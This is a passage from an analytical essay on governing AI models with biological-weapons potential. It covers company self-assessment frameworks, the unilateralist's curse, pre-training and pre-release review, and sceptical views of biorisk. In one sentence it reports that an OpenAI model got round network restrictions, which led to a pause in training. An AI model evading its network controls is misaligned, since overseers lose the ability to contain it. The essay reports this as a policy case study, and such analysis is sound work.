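| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |

Because the weights are identical, most of the gap probably comes from refusals rather than knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% threshold that suggests High capability, while its ordinary score was just below the threshold. With the adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating. OpenAI chose the stricter method, but a developer that wanted a lower rating could have used the ordinary score.

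Named officers then decide. At OpenAI, staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders, which recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

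Outsiders may take part in assessments, but for biological risks the company usually decides whether they do. OpenAI brings in independent testers if it thinks a release needs them and suitable ones are available. Anthropic must get an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model could automate AI research and the public report omits important information. A model could cross the CB-2 threshold without triggering that requirement.

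When a model crosses a threshold, its developer adds safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic's include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, and says it will brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. These safeguards may make the model refuse, catch misusers before they get far, or limit access to people the company trusts. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

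The process ends with publication. OpenAI publishes its tests and the reasons for its decision with each major release, plus information on safeguards for models above High. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In its reports, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Kuhlau's conditions require individual scientists to make the same comparison, which few could make alone.

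### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI used this process in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written in its framework that its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards, but that models that could were coming soon. In June, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI expected its future models to carry a higher risk of helping people create bioweapons.

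To decide whether the High threshold applied, OpenAI had to ask whether the agent could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In the system card, the safety document it published with the launch, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High. The framework allows this because the decision rests on all the evidence, including both test scores and doubts about the tests.

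OpenAI therefore launched the agent with the safeguards that a High model needs. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set automated monitors to check conversations about biology, and prepared to act against users who broke the rules.

The precaution makes sense because underestimating the agent would have been much worse than overestimating it. If OpenAI overestimated it, some biologists were wrongly refused help, whereas underestimating it might have given a beginner real help with a weapon. The decision is fairly good evidence that a company will act before it has proof of danger. It is weaker evidence that a company would give up a product, since OpenAI released this one straight away.

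Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in May 2025, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon took a similar position. By the end of 2025, all four companies had moved from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capability to relying on safeguards to keep their most capable models safe.

What a developer has to show depends on whether its model has the knowledge to help make a weapon. Users can't talk a model into helping if it lacks that knowledge, but if it has it, the developer must keep its filters and monitors working against everyone who tries to get past them, for as long as the model is available. Only the developer can see all of its users' conversations, which strengthens the case for leaving assessment to it. But the developer is then judging its own security as well as its model's knowledge, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

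The approach also works much better for models that stay on a company's computers. Once a university has published a model's weights, it has to rely on the limits of the model's abilities or on what the university left out of the training data. Company frameworks are therefore a poor template for many biological AI models, even where their thresholds would fit.

### What about the money?

The obvious objection is that developers profit from a favourable result. A company can start selling a model it finds safe, but may have to delay or restrict one it finds dangerous, or pay for more safeguards. A university group has less money at stake, but if it finds a danger it may lose a publication or see a rival publish first.

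Defenders reply that a company also has a lot to lose if its assessment is wrong. If its model helped someone carry out an attack, customers would leave, good staff might too, and victims would sue. Governments are also turning company promises into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

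Defenders can also point to decisions that delayed companies' work or raised their expenses. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After one of its models got round network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI accepts that its safety requirements slow down releases. It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These delays and expenses matter to a company competing with rivals, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always choose the quickest route to market.

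However, most of these decisions followed computer-security failures, including an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The failures came to light within days or weeks and had victims who could complain. A company that underestimated how much its model could help someone carry out a biological attack might get no such warning. Years could pass without an attack, and the company would look as responsible as one that had tested properly. Reputation therefore gives companies a strong reason to fix mistakes the public can see, but less reason to look for hidden ones.

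Liability has a similar weakness. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a pandemic could do far more damage than that. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, but the expected loss to the company is at most $50 million. So the threat of a lawsuit deters companies least from causing the largest harms, which worry biosecurity researchers most. It probably deters a small academic group even less. Lawyers would also have to prove that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without the model.

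The companies' own policies allow competition to influence their safeguards. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It would first have to conclude that lowering them didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do at each threshold but says it can't commit to all of it alone, because if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. These limits are sensible, but a company would be applying them when it had the most to gain from going ahead.

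Companies also judge their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, and the reasons it gave were plausible, but it decided for itself how serious they were and what the new requirement would be.

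Employees who might resist are in a similar position, because the company's leaders can reorganise them. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had worked on extreme risks, and divided responsibility for biological and other threats among other units, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The new arrangement may work better, but outsiders had no say in it and can't easily find out whether it does.

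Anthropic doesn't defend self-assessment as a permanent arrangement. In its policy, it says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that independent bodies could review developers' arguments voluntarily until governments set up such a system.

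## The case for outside review before training and before release

Advocates of outside review want to give such independent bodies real authority over biological AI models as well as language models. They argue that no developer should be the only judge of its own model. The developer gets the benefits of a release while other people bear most of the harm, so it may accept more risk than the public would, even if it has measured the risk correctly.

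Researchers who assess their own models may misjudge the risk, because few people who can build a model know much about biosecurity. Bloomfield and colleagues add that academics are under pressure to publish quickly and have no standard way to assess a model's risks. They conclude that voluntary assessment won't be sufficient, and compare models with other hazardous research. Medical studies on people and work with live Ebola virus go through formal oversight before they begin, rather than relying only on scientists' promises to protect participants or handle the virus safely.

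Self-assessment has a further problem that neither better training nor better incentives for developers would solve, so these alone could not replace outside review.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups that all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects all the others, and each judges for itself whether the action would do more good than harm. Some judge too favourably and some too harshly, and the action happens if even one group favours it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

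Suppose ten groups each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their judgements are independent, the probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one releases its model is about 65%. With twenty equally careful groups, it rises to about 88%. In general, if N groups each have a probability p of making the mistake, the probability of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

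The 65% figure assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent, so one group's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it. If all ten groups relied on the same faulty test and read its results the same way, they would all reach the same conclusion, and the probability of a release would be only 10%. Real groups read the same papers and use similar methods, but their staff and concerns differ. Their mistakes probably overlap in part, which would put the true figure somewhere between 10% and 65%.

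Open weights make the problem worse, because a single release gives everyone the model and nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, though undoing it still has drawbacks.

One of three proposed solutions is for the groups to share their evidence and talk until they agree. But groups may not know about each other, they may still disagree after talking, and detailed evidence about how a model could help an attacker is itself dangerous to share.

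Each group could instead become more cautious on its own, as sensible bidders do at an auction. They bid less than their own estimate of an item's worth because the winner is often someone who overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is needed in a simple case where the true value of the action and the groups' errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A group with one counterpart should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54, and a group with three counterparts only if it estimates the value at above 1. A laboratory probably could not do this calculation for a real model, because it would have to know how many rivals it had and how large its own and their errors tended to be.

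The last option is to let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." A group can still believe that its model is safe, but it doesn't release the model until the agreed procedure allows it. That procedure could be a majority vote, a law or an independent review.

Suppose one outside body reviews all ten dangerous models. Like the developers, it has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving them, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. If the models are so alike that it approves all or none, a release requires two errors, and the probability of at least one release falls from about 65% to about 6.5%. Most of that gain disappears if the reviewer only reads the developers' own test results, because it will tend to repeat their mistakes. A useful reviewer therefore needs its own tests and staff.

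The same arithmetic is a reason to prefer one competent review to several separate vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. If a university, a funder, a government agency and a journal could each veto a harmless model, and each independently had a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting, together they would block about 34% of harmless models.

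Critics of the argument can appeal to history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries' objections. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the historical objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too obedient, so a push towards acting alone may have corrected for this.

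The historical objection is a good reason to protect people who disclose information, including employees who think their company's model is dangerous, but a weaker reason to let each group release such a model when it likes. A rule could require approval for releases and still leave everyone free to give warnings.

### Testing before release

In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the United States give a federal agency the power to have certain biological AI models tested before release, and to impose safety measures if the tests showed they were needed. They wanted the law to cover only a narrow class of advanced models, because they thought trying to control a vast range of AI research would do more harm than good.

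A model would fall into this class if its developers trained it on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures using a very large amount of computing, for example more than 10^26 operations. It would also qualify if they used less computing but trained it on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking viral genes to a virus's ability to spread in a pandemic. Most biological models are small, so the first rule would probably cover very few of those that universities build. The second matters more for university models, though it would miss a model trained on dangerous data already available to everyone.

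The evaluators would test for capabilities of concern, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Making the pathogen to test this could be dangerous, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest harmless substitutes. For instance, evaluators could test whether AI-controlled robots could build a dangerous pathogen without human help by having them try to build a benign one. Officials would decide beforehand what counted as a meaningful advance, such as automating a certain percentage of the steps.

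Officials would start from a presumption in favour of openness, but if a model did badly on these tests, they could limit who had access to it or require its developer to keep it on a controlled service. The rules would apply whoever paid for the research, which matters because companies have built some of the leading models without federal money. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't expect the tests to find a substantial risk in the models of 2024. They wanted the system in place first because scientists could already produce high-quality data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and would soon be able to produce more of it at lower cost.

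They also considered whether compulsory screening of DNA orders would be enough. They support it, but think determined attackers could sometimes get round it, so they also want models tested.

Governments have built part of this system for frontier language models, but without the compulsory powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the US centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, to help design the tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also tests companies' models.

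Developers decide how much access and time these evaluators get. In late 2024 the two government institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including on biology. They published reports on both models and warned that their time and resources had been limited. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given outside testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A few days may be enough to run an automated set of questions, but not to find out whether a patient expert could get something dangerous out of the model.

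The arrangement also affects who may publish. The government institutes have issued some reports under their own names, while SecureBio's findings on OpenAI's models have appeared in OpenAI's system cards, where the company decides how to present them. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to be tactful. A legal right to test would remove that pressure. Evaluators would still have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but they could publish their overall conclusion without the developer's permission.

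Illinois's SB 315 adds another kind of legal check by requiring audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit can be very useful for checking whether a company has done what it promised, such as running a test or telling its board the result. But a company can follow a weak procedure perfectly, so an audit of its conduct can't replace an independent test of its model. An audit also won't help much with a university group that has no safety policy to audit.

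### Review before training

Tests before release come too late to change a model's training data, so Hanke and colleagues propose that the small share of biological models that might be dangerous undergo a risk–benefit review before training. Some members of the protein designers' initiative have also called for review before and after development.

The review has five parts. The first is a trigger for deciding which models need a review. The second and third assess the model's risks and benefits separately. The fourth combines the two assessments, and the fifth recommends precautions in proportion to the danger.

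A model can trigger the review if its builders can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to use sensitive data, as defined by the Biosecurity Data Levels. Capabilities of concern include helping people get round existing defences, for example by designing proteins that work like a known harmful one but that DNA-screening software may not recognise.

The Biosecurity Data Levels sort biological datasets into five levels, from 0 to 4, according to how much they could contribute to a model's dangerous capabilities. Access controls get stricter with each level, and a plan to train on any data from levels 1 to 4 triggers a review. The system relies on models usually doing worse at tasks that are further from their training data. Models trained without viral sequences, for instance, do worse on tasks involving viruses.

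The data trigger requires less judgement from the builders, who may struggle to predict what their model will be able to do but should know which datasets they plan to use. But it only works if somebody has classified the datasets, and Hanke and colleagues say experts still need to define the levels in more detail.

### A virus model under review

A hypothetical university team wants to build a model that predicts which animals a virus can infect and how mutations would change that. The team hopes to help veterinary agencies decide which wildlife viruses to monitor. It will study one family of viruses, a few of which infect people. It plans to train the model on public genomes and unpublished measurements from a partner laboratory, then publish the weights.

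The team is trying to build a model that can predict which hosts a virus can infect, a capability that experts consider among the most concerning. If the partner's measurements also fall into level 3 of the data system, the project meets both triggers. The lead researcher then has to flag the project, and a university board reviews it.

To assess risk, the reviewers first consider what the model could do. They should assume that the team will succeed, because it would be odd to approve a project on the grounds that it will probably fail. The model would have one clear capability of concern, which is serious because some of the viruses infect people. The risk score is lower because the model covers only one family of viruses. A model that worked across many kinds of virus would give attackers more options.

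The partner's data raise the score because they are sensitive and of high quality, and because nobody else has them. The model would probably be better than anything already available, so it would make more difference to an attacker than a model that anyone could match using public data. The plan to publish the weights raises the score further, because strangers could then change the model and use it without anybody noticing.

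In the benefit assessment, Hanke and colleagues want developers to show a clear use in public health in the near future and explain how the model would lead to it, how long that would take and what else would have to go right. A general hope that the model will help prevent pandemics isn't enough. Reviewers can consider vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests, early warning and pathogen monitoring. In this case, the team produces a letter from a veterinary agency that would use the predictions to plan next year's sampling. The reviewers also ask whether the agency could do nearly as well with a less dangerous method, and conclude that it couldn't.

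The reviewers then have to combine the two assessments. If they give the original plan 8 out of 10 for risk and 6 for benefit, subtracting one from the other would assume that a point of risk matters exactly as much as a point of benefit. Hanke and colleagues want a combined score that includes considerations missing from the two scores, but they don't offer a formula, and they accept that researchers have yet to work out the scoring and the cut-off points.

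The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the project. The agency needs the model's predictions but not its weights, so the team could offer the model only through managed access. Reviewers might then lower the risk score from 8 to 4 and the benefit score to 5. The managed-access plan is clearly better, even if reviewers disagree about how bad a risk of 8 is.

The usual precaution at this stage is to leave dangerous data out of the training set, which takes little effort and has to happen before training. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without some viral data and still worked well overall. Leaving data out is much less useful for a model whose whole purpose is to predict what viruses do. If the agency cares only about animals, the team could perhaps drop the viruses that infect people, but it can't drop viruses altogether.

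The board therefore relies more on controlling access. It could recommend a trusted research environment, a closed online workspace where approved researchers run the model and a custodian checks the results before they leave. It could also ask the team to leave some details out of its paper. It could agree in advance how later test results would affect the model's release. For example, if the finished model makes good predictions for viruses outside its training data, the team will release it only through managed access. As a last resort, the board could recommend that nobody build the model, if it would be very useful to attackers, do little good and remain dangerous whatever precautions the team took.

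Review before training suits purpose-built biological models because their builders set out to create the relevant capability. Chatbots aren't designed to help plan biological attacks, so a reviewer who read the plans for one before training would learn little about how well it might do so, and companies have to test it afterwards. Tests after training are also harder to standardise for biological models, which take different inputs and do very different things. Some tests need laboratory work with safe organisms, and a university group may not be able to afford any of this testing.

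Large general-purpose biological models fall in between, and reviewers have to rely more on the training data and on how easily someone could adapt the model later. A review before training would help decide what data to leave out, but the models would still need testing before release.

The most practical place for the review is probably the grant application, since a funder can refuse to pay. But few funders are ready to do this for models. Several funders belong to an international compact, run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, under which they review projects for biosecurity before funding them. When Hanke and colleagues wrote, however, the compact's recent guidance didn't yet apply to computational work.

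### What governments require of computational work

American policy has moved away from reviewing models. The 2024 policy on dual-use research recommended, but did not require, that institutions review and plan safeguards for computational models that directly enable someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a new biological agent or toxin. The rest of the policy was compulsory and not very popular with research institutions. COGR, an association that represents them, said that it vastly expanded the work that needed review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers and reviewers.

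The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the same month as the executive order that led to its replacement. The order mostly concerned laboratories. According to the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, responded by ending or suspending support for "dangerous gain-of-function research." NIH defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, and a group that only trains a model isn't working on an infectious agent.

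The United States Government (2026) has since issued the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work is intended to achieve, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. Work that might have such an outcome must first go to an independent review body. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old system relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on the possible consequences of the research.

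The new policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the policy does cover plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. The controls therefore apply when someone wants to use federal money to work on a design in the laboratory, but they don't stop that person from publishing the model that produced it.

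It is less clear whether model builders must at least check if the policy covers their work. Institutions that receive federal funds must evaluate all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life science. But the definitions concern research *with* a biological agent, and building a model that handles only sequences probably doesn't count. The earlier recommendation to review dangerous models is gone, and the new policy doesn't replace it. The White House science office will bring together officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

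This is odd, because the new policy already has many of the procedures that a review of models would need. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into a risky category. Institutions must have a review panel of at least five people with no conflict of interest, and an independent national body examines the difficult cases. That body may also randomly check up to 25% of the projects declared harmless. Researchers who make a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Hanke and colleagues worry that a lead researcher might not flag a model if a review could cost money or put a grant at risk, and random checks would make that less tempting.

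Hanke and colleagues had suggested that NIH could include AI models in its biosafety rules as it modernised them. The draft that NIH (2026) published in August covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards. NIH is still considering the draft and could in principle add computational work, but that work would fit awkwardly in a rule about germs, cells and toxins.

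UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, took a different approach in its 2025 statement, which names AI among the technologies that could create a risk of misuse in research on pathogens and toxins. The statement encourages researchers and institutions to seek independent advice and oversight so that the expected benefits "significantly outweigh the risks," but it recommends self-governance. UKRI says its funding terms ensure that researchers consider misuse, but Hanke and colleagues found no further information on how it puts this into practice.

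The British government would encourage a team with our virus model to get an outside opinion, but it apparently hasn't defined a procedure for doing so. The US government has a detailed procedure that probably wouldn't cover the model. Neither government clearly requires an independent review before training.

### Delay, disagreement and scarce expertise

The most common complaint about review is that it slows useful science, and critics can cite plenty of evidence from the United States. The government suspended potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still said that the research NIH had identified was paused until the agency issued its own rules. The policy had set agencies a deadline of 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question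 New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears among infectious-disease specialists that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Part of this delay came from suspending work before a review system existed, which review doesn't require. The new American body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and within 30 in urgent cases. If it does so while a team is waiting for a grant decision, the review may add little time. Hanke and colleagues propose starting with a voluntary system and making it compulsory only if it proves useful and workable.

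The number of models under review matters even more. Hanke and colleagues stress that most biological models pose no substantial risk and that a broad trigger for review would delay harmless work. If a trigger covered one in twenty of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, reviewers would have about 60 to examine. If it covered half, they would have about 600 and would probably become slow or careless.

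Reviewers will also disagree. Experts already interpret phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" differently in laboratory research, and they have even less information when the model doesn't exist yet. Poor drafting makes this worse. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the new American policy's vague wording will complicate matters. Hanke and colleagues suggest standard criteria with worked examples, training, and at least two independent reviewers for each case. They also propose an anonymous register of past decisions, so that reviewers can see how others handled similar models and researchers can measure how often reviewers agree.

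Even when reviewers disagree, a panel can be more reliable than a single judge. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently, the majority will be wrong only about 3% of the time. As with the developers, the gain depends on their making different mistakes, so three biologists from the same department would be a poor panel. Disagreement also shows how uncertain the judgement is, which nobody sees when a developer makes it alone. A review that starts only when the developer asks for it will miss whatever the developer misses, so it also matters how well scientists recognise danger in their own work.

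A shortage of experts makes outside review difficult. A good reviewer needs to understand AI, biosecurity and national security, and very few people understand all three. Some of the relevant intelligence is secret, so a university panel won't see it. Hanke and colleagues warn that if governments give this work to existing university boards without adding staff, the boards may do both this and their current work worse. Governments can also overlook a relevant field. The policy for the new American review body lists the fields its members should come from, including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The list omits AI, although the body may add other fields.

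Scarce expertise is a reason not to leave risk review to developers. If a country has only a few dozen people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, they can't work in every laboratory that might build one. A shared national panel would let hundreds of groups use the same few experts, with university boards handling the easy cases. Some panel members could also have access to classified information. The country would still depend on a small number of people, who might share the same blind spots.

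### Flight to laxer places

Strict rules in one country may push developers to another. Hanke and colleagues accept that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews could drive the work to places with poor oversight and increase the overall risk. Model development is easier to move than a high-security laboratory because a team mainly needs computers and data. Once a team publishes its weights abroad, people in the stricter country can download them too.

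Bostrom and colleagues see the unilateralist's curse operating between countries as well as between laboratories. If every developer obeys its national law, the country that views a release most favourably will be the one that allows it.

A national review can still help if many of the developers are in that country. In the earlier example of ten groups with dangerous models, if seven are in a country whose reviewers catch every mistake, only three can still release a model by mistake. The probability that at least one does so falls from about 65% to about 27%. If two of the seven then move abroad to avoid the review, the probability rises to about 41%, which is still lower than with no review. The result would be different if the rules drove nearly everyone away, or if the groups that left were also the most careless.

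Bloomfield and colleagues found that biological model development was fairly concentrated in a few countries in 2024. Of 59 publications on such models, 58% had an American author, and 83% had authors in four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany. American authors contributed to 18 of the 20 models that had used the most computing. An agreement among a few governments could therefore have covered most of the important models at the time. Bloomfield and colleagues want countries to harmonise their standards, but they think those with the most advanced technology should go ahead with effective evaluations even if this makes standards somewhat less uniform.

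Developers can also avoid a rule without leaving the country if it applies only to publicly funded work. Under the new American policy, an institution that receives federal funds must report its privately funded dangerous research each year, while one that receives none is only encouraged to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. A model review requirement limited to federal grants would have the same gap and would miss many of the companies that can afford to build the most capable models.

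## The case against heavy duties

Every review takes researchers' time and money, and sceptics doubt that the danger justifies much of either. They argue that governments and companies are writing rules for a danger that nobody has properly described or measured, though they don't claim that AI could never help anyone make a biological weapon. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observe that many headlines give the impression that AI puts sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach.

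*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the sceptical case in detail. Its 13 co-authors came from universities, a research institute and two language-model companies, Cohere and Mistral, which might have to obey any new rules. They reviewed the public research and asked whether anyone had a sound threat model for AI and biology, and whether the available tests could check it.

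### Two threat models and four studies

One review first examined the threat that a language model could help an attacker gather information and plan, and found four studies of it. In one, from 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they hadn't checked what the students could have found online without a chatbot.

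RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model didn't produce significantly better plans. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 people, half with biology doctorates and half undergraduates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but didn't publish enough detail to show whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

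A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model gave no help. Suppose researchers give 50 people a model and 50 people only the internet, and the model really doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. By the usual statistical standard, they would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small but still conclude that current chatbots don't meaningfully increase the risk. The studies were too small to support that conclusion with much confidence.

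Their stronger point is that planning comes early in an attack, and they knew of no study that measured how better information affects the later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. A 2026 laboratory trial has since strengthened this part of their case. Novices who used mid-2025 models showed no statistically significant overall improvement, although there were signs that the models helped with some steps.

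Other developments have weakened the case. In the 2024 version of their paper, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's assurance that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. In the final version (2025), they removed that assurance and cited Anthropic's view that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed people on several biology tests. They still concluded that the harm was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat." They had also reasoned that language models were unlikely to be dangerous if the models lacked specialised biological data and couldn't take part in later stages of an attack. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI sells a life-sciences model connected to dozens of scientific tools.

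In the second threat model, a biological AI model helps someone find a new toxin or design a worse pathogen. Peppin and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt it:

- The models were unreliable. Even AlphaFold's predicted protein structures worked less well in drug-design software than structures measured in a laboratory.
- Only people with considerable skill and equipment could use the results.
- Good biological data were scarce, expensive and often private, so a model might never learn what an attacker wanted to know.

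The first reason is weaker now. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria worked better than the best natural ones scientists had found. But these viruses have small genomes, and the success was narrow.

The third reason has also lost some force. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2, whose builders had left some viral data out of its training. The model could still learn something about the effects of mutations and about virulence, and later changes to the model sometimes undid the filtering. The researchers tested only one model and did not examine some other dangerous capabilities, such as predicting which hosts a virus can infect. The need for skill and equipment is the reason that has held up best.

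### Why instructions may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has studied the history of weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that threat assessments give too much weight to written information and neglect tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and often can't put into words.

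One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years, bringing the total to five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

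Some of this knowledge is spread across a team, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Each stage of a weapons programme also needs different skills, and secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from one another. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He first said it would be easy, but changed his mind after going through the process stage by stage at her request.

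She doubts that a chatbot can replace this experience. A novice can't tell when the chatbot's instructions are wrong, and has to adapt even correct ones to local equipment and conditions. An expert can judge the advice better but still has to test it in a laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that relying on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security." They argue that language models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because explosives aren't alive, and Ouagrham-Gormley thinks biological weapons are especially hard to make because living organisms are unpredictable. But her best examples are state programmes that aimed to produce weapons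 reliably and in quantity, and a group that wanted to start a single outbreak might need less.

Automation could also reduce the hands-on skill an attacker needs. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the possibility of automated laboratories that people run remotely. According to an overview from the University of Cambridge, AI may not transform the threat but could erode the skill barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

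Ouagrham-Gormley told the same 2024 meeting that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating biological models. She wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in real experiments and record what goes wrong. In the meantime, she would strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, because both disrupt secret programmes. Her argument is a good reason not to restrict a model based on an imagined worst case, but a much weaker reason to excuse developers from testing their models, since testing is one way to understand the capability.

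### What does the model add?

Sceptics also think a model should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what attackers already have. They call this addition marginal risk, which is broader than uplift because it accounts for defences. If a model helps someone design a dangerous sequence but every DNA company would refuse the order, the marginal risk may be small even if the uplift is large.

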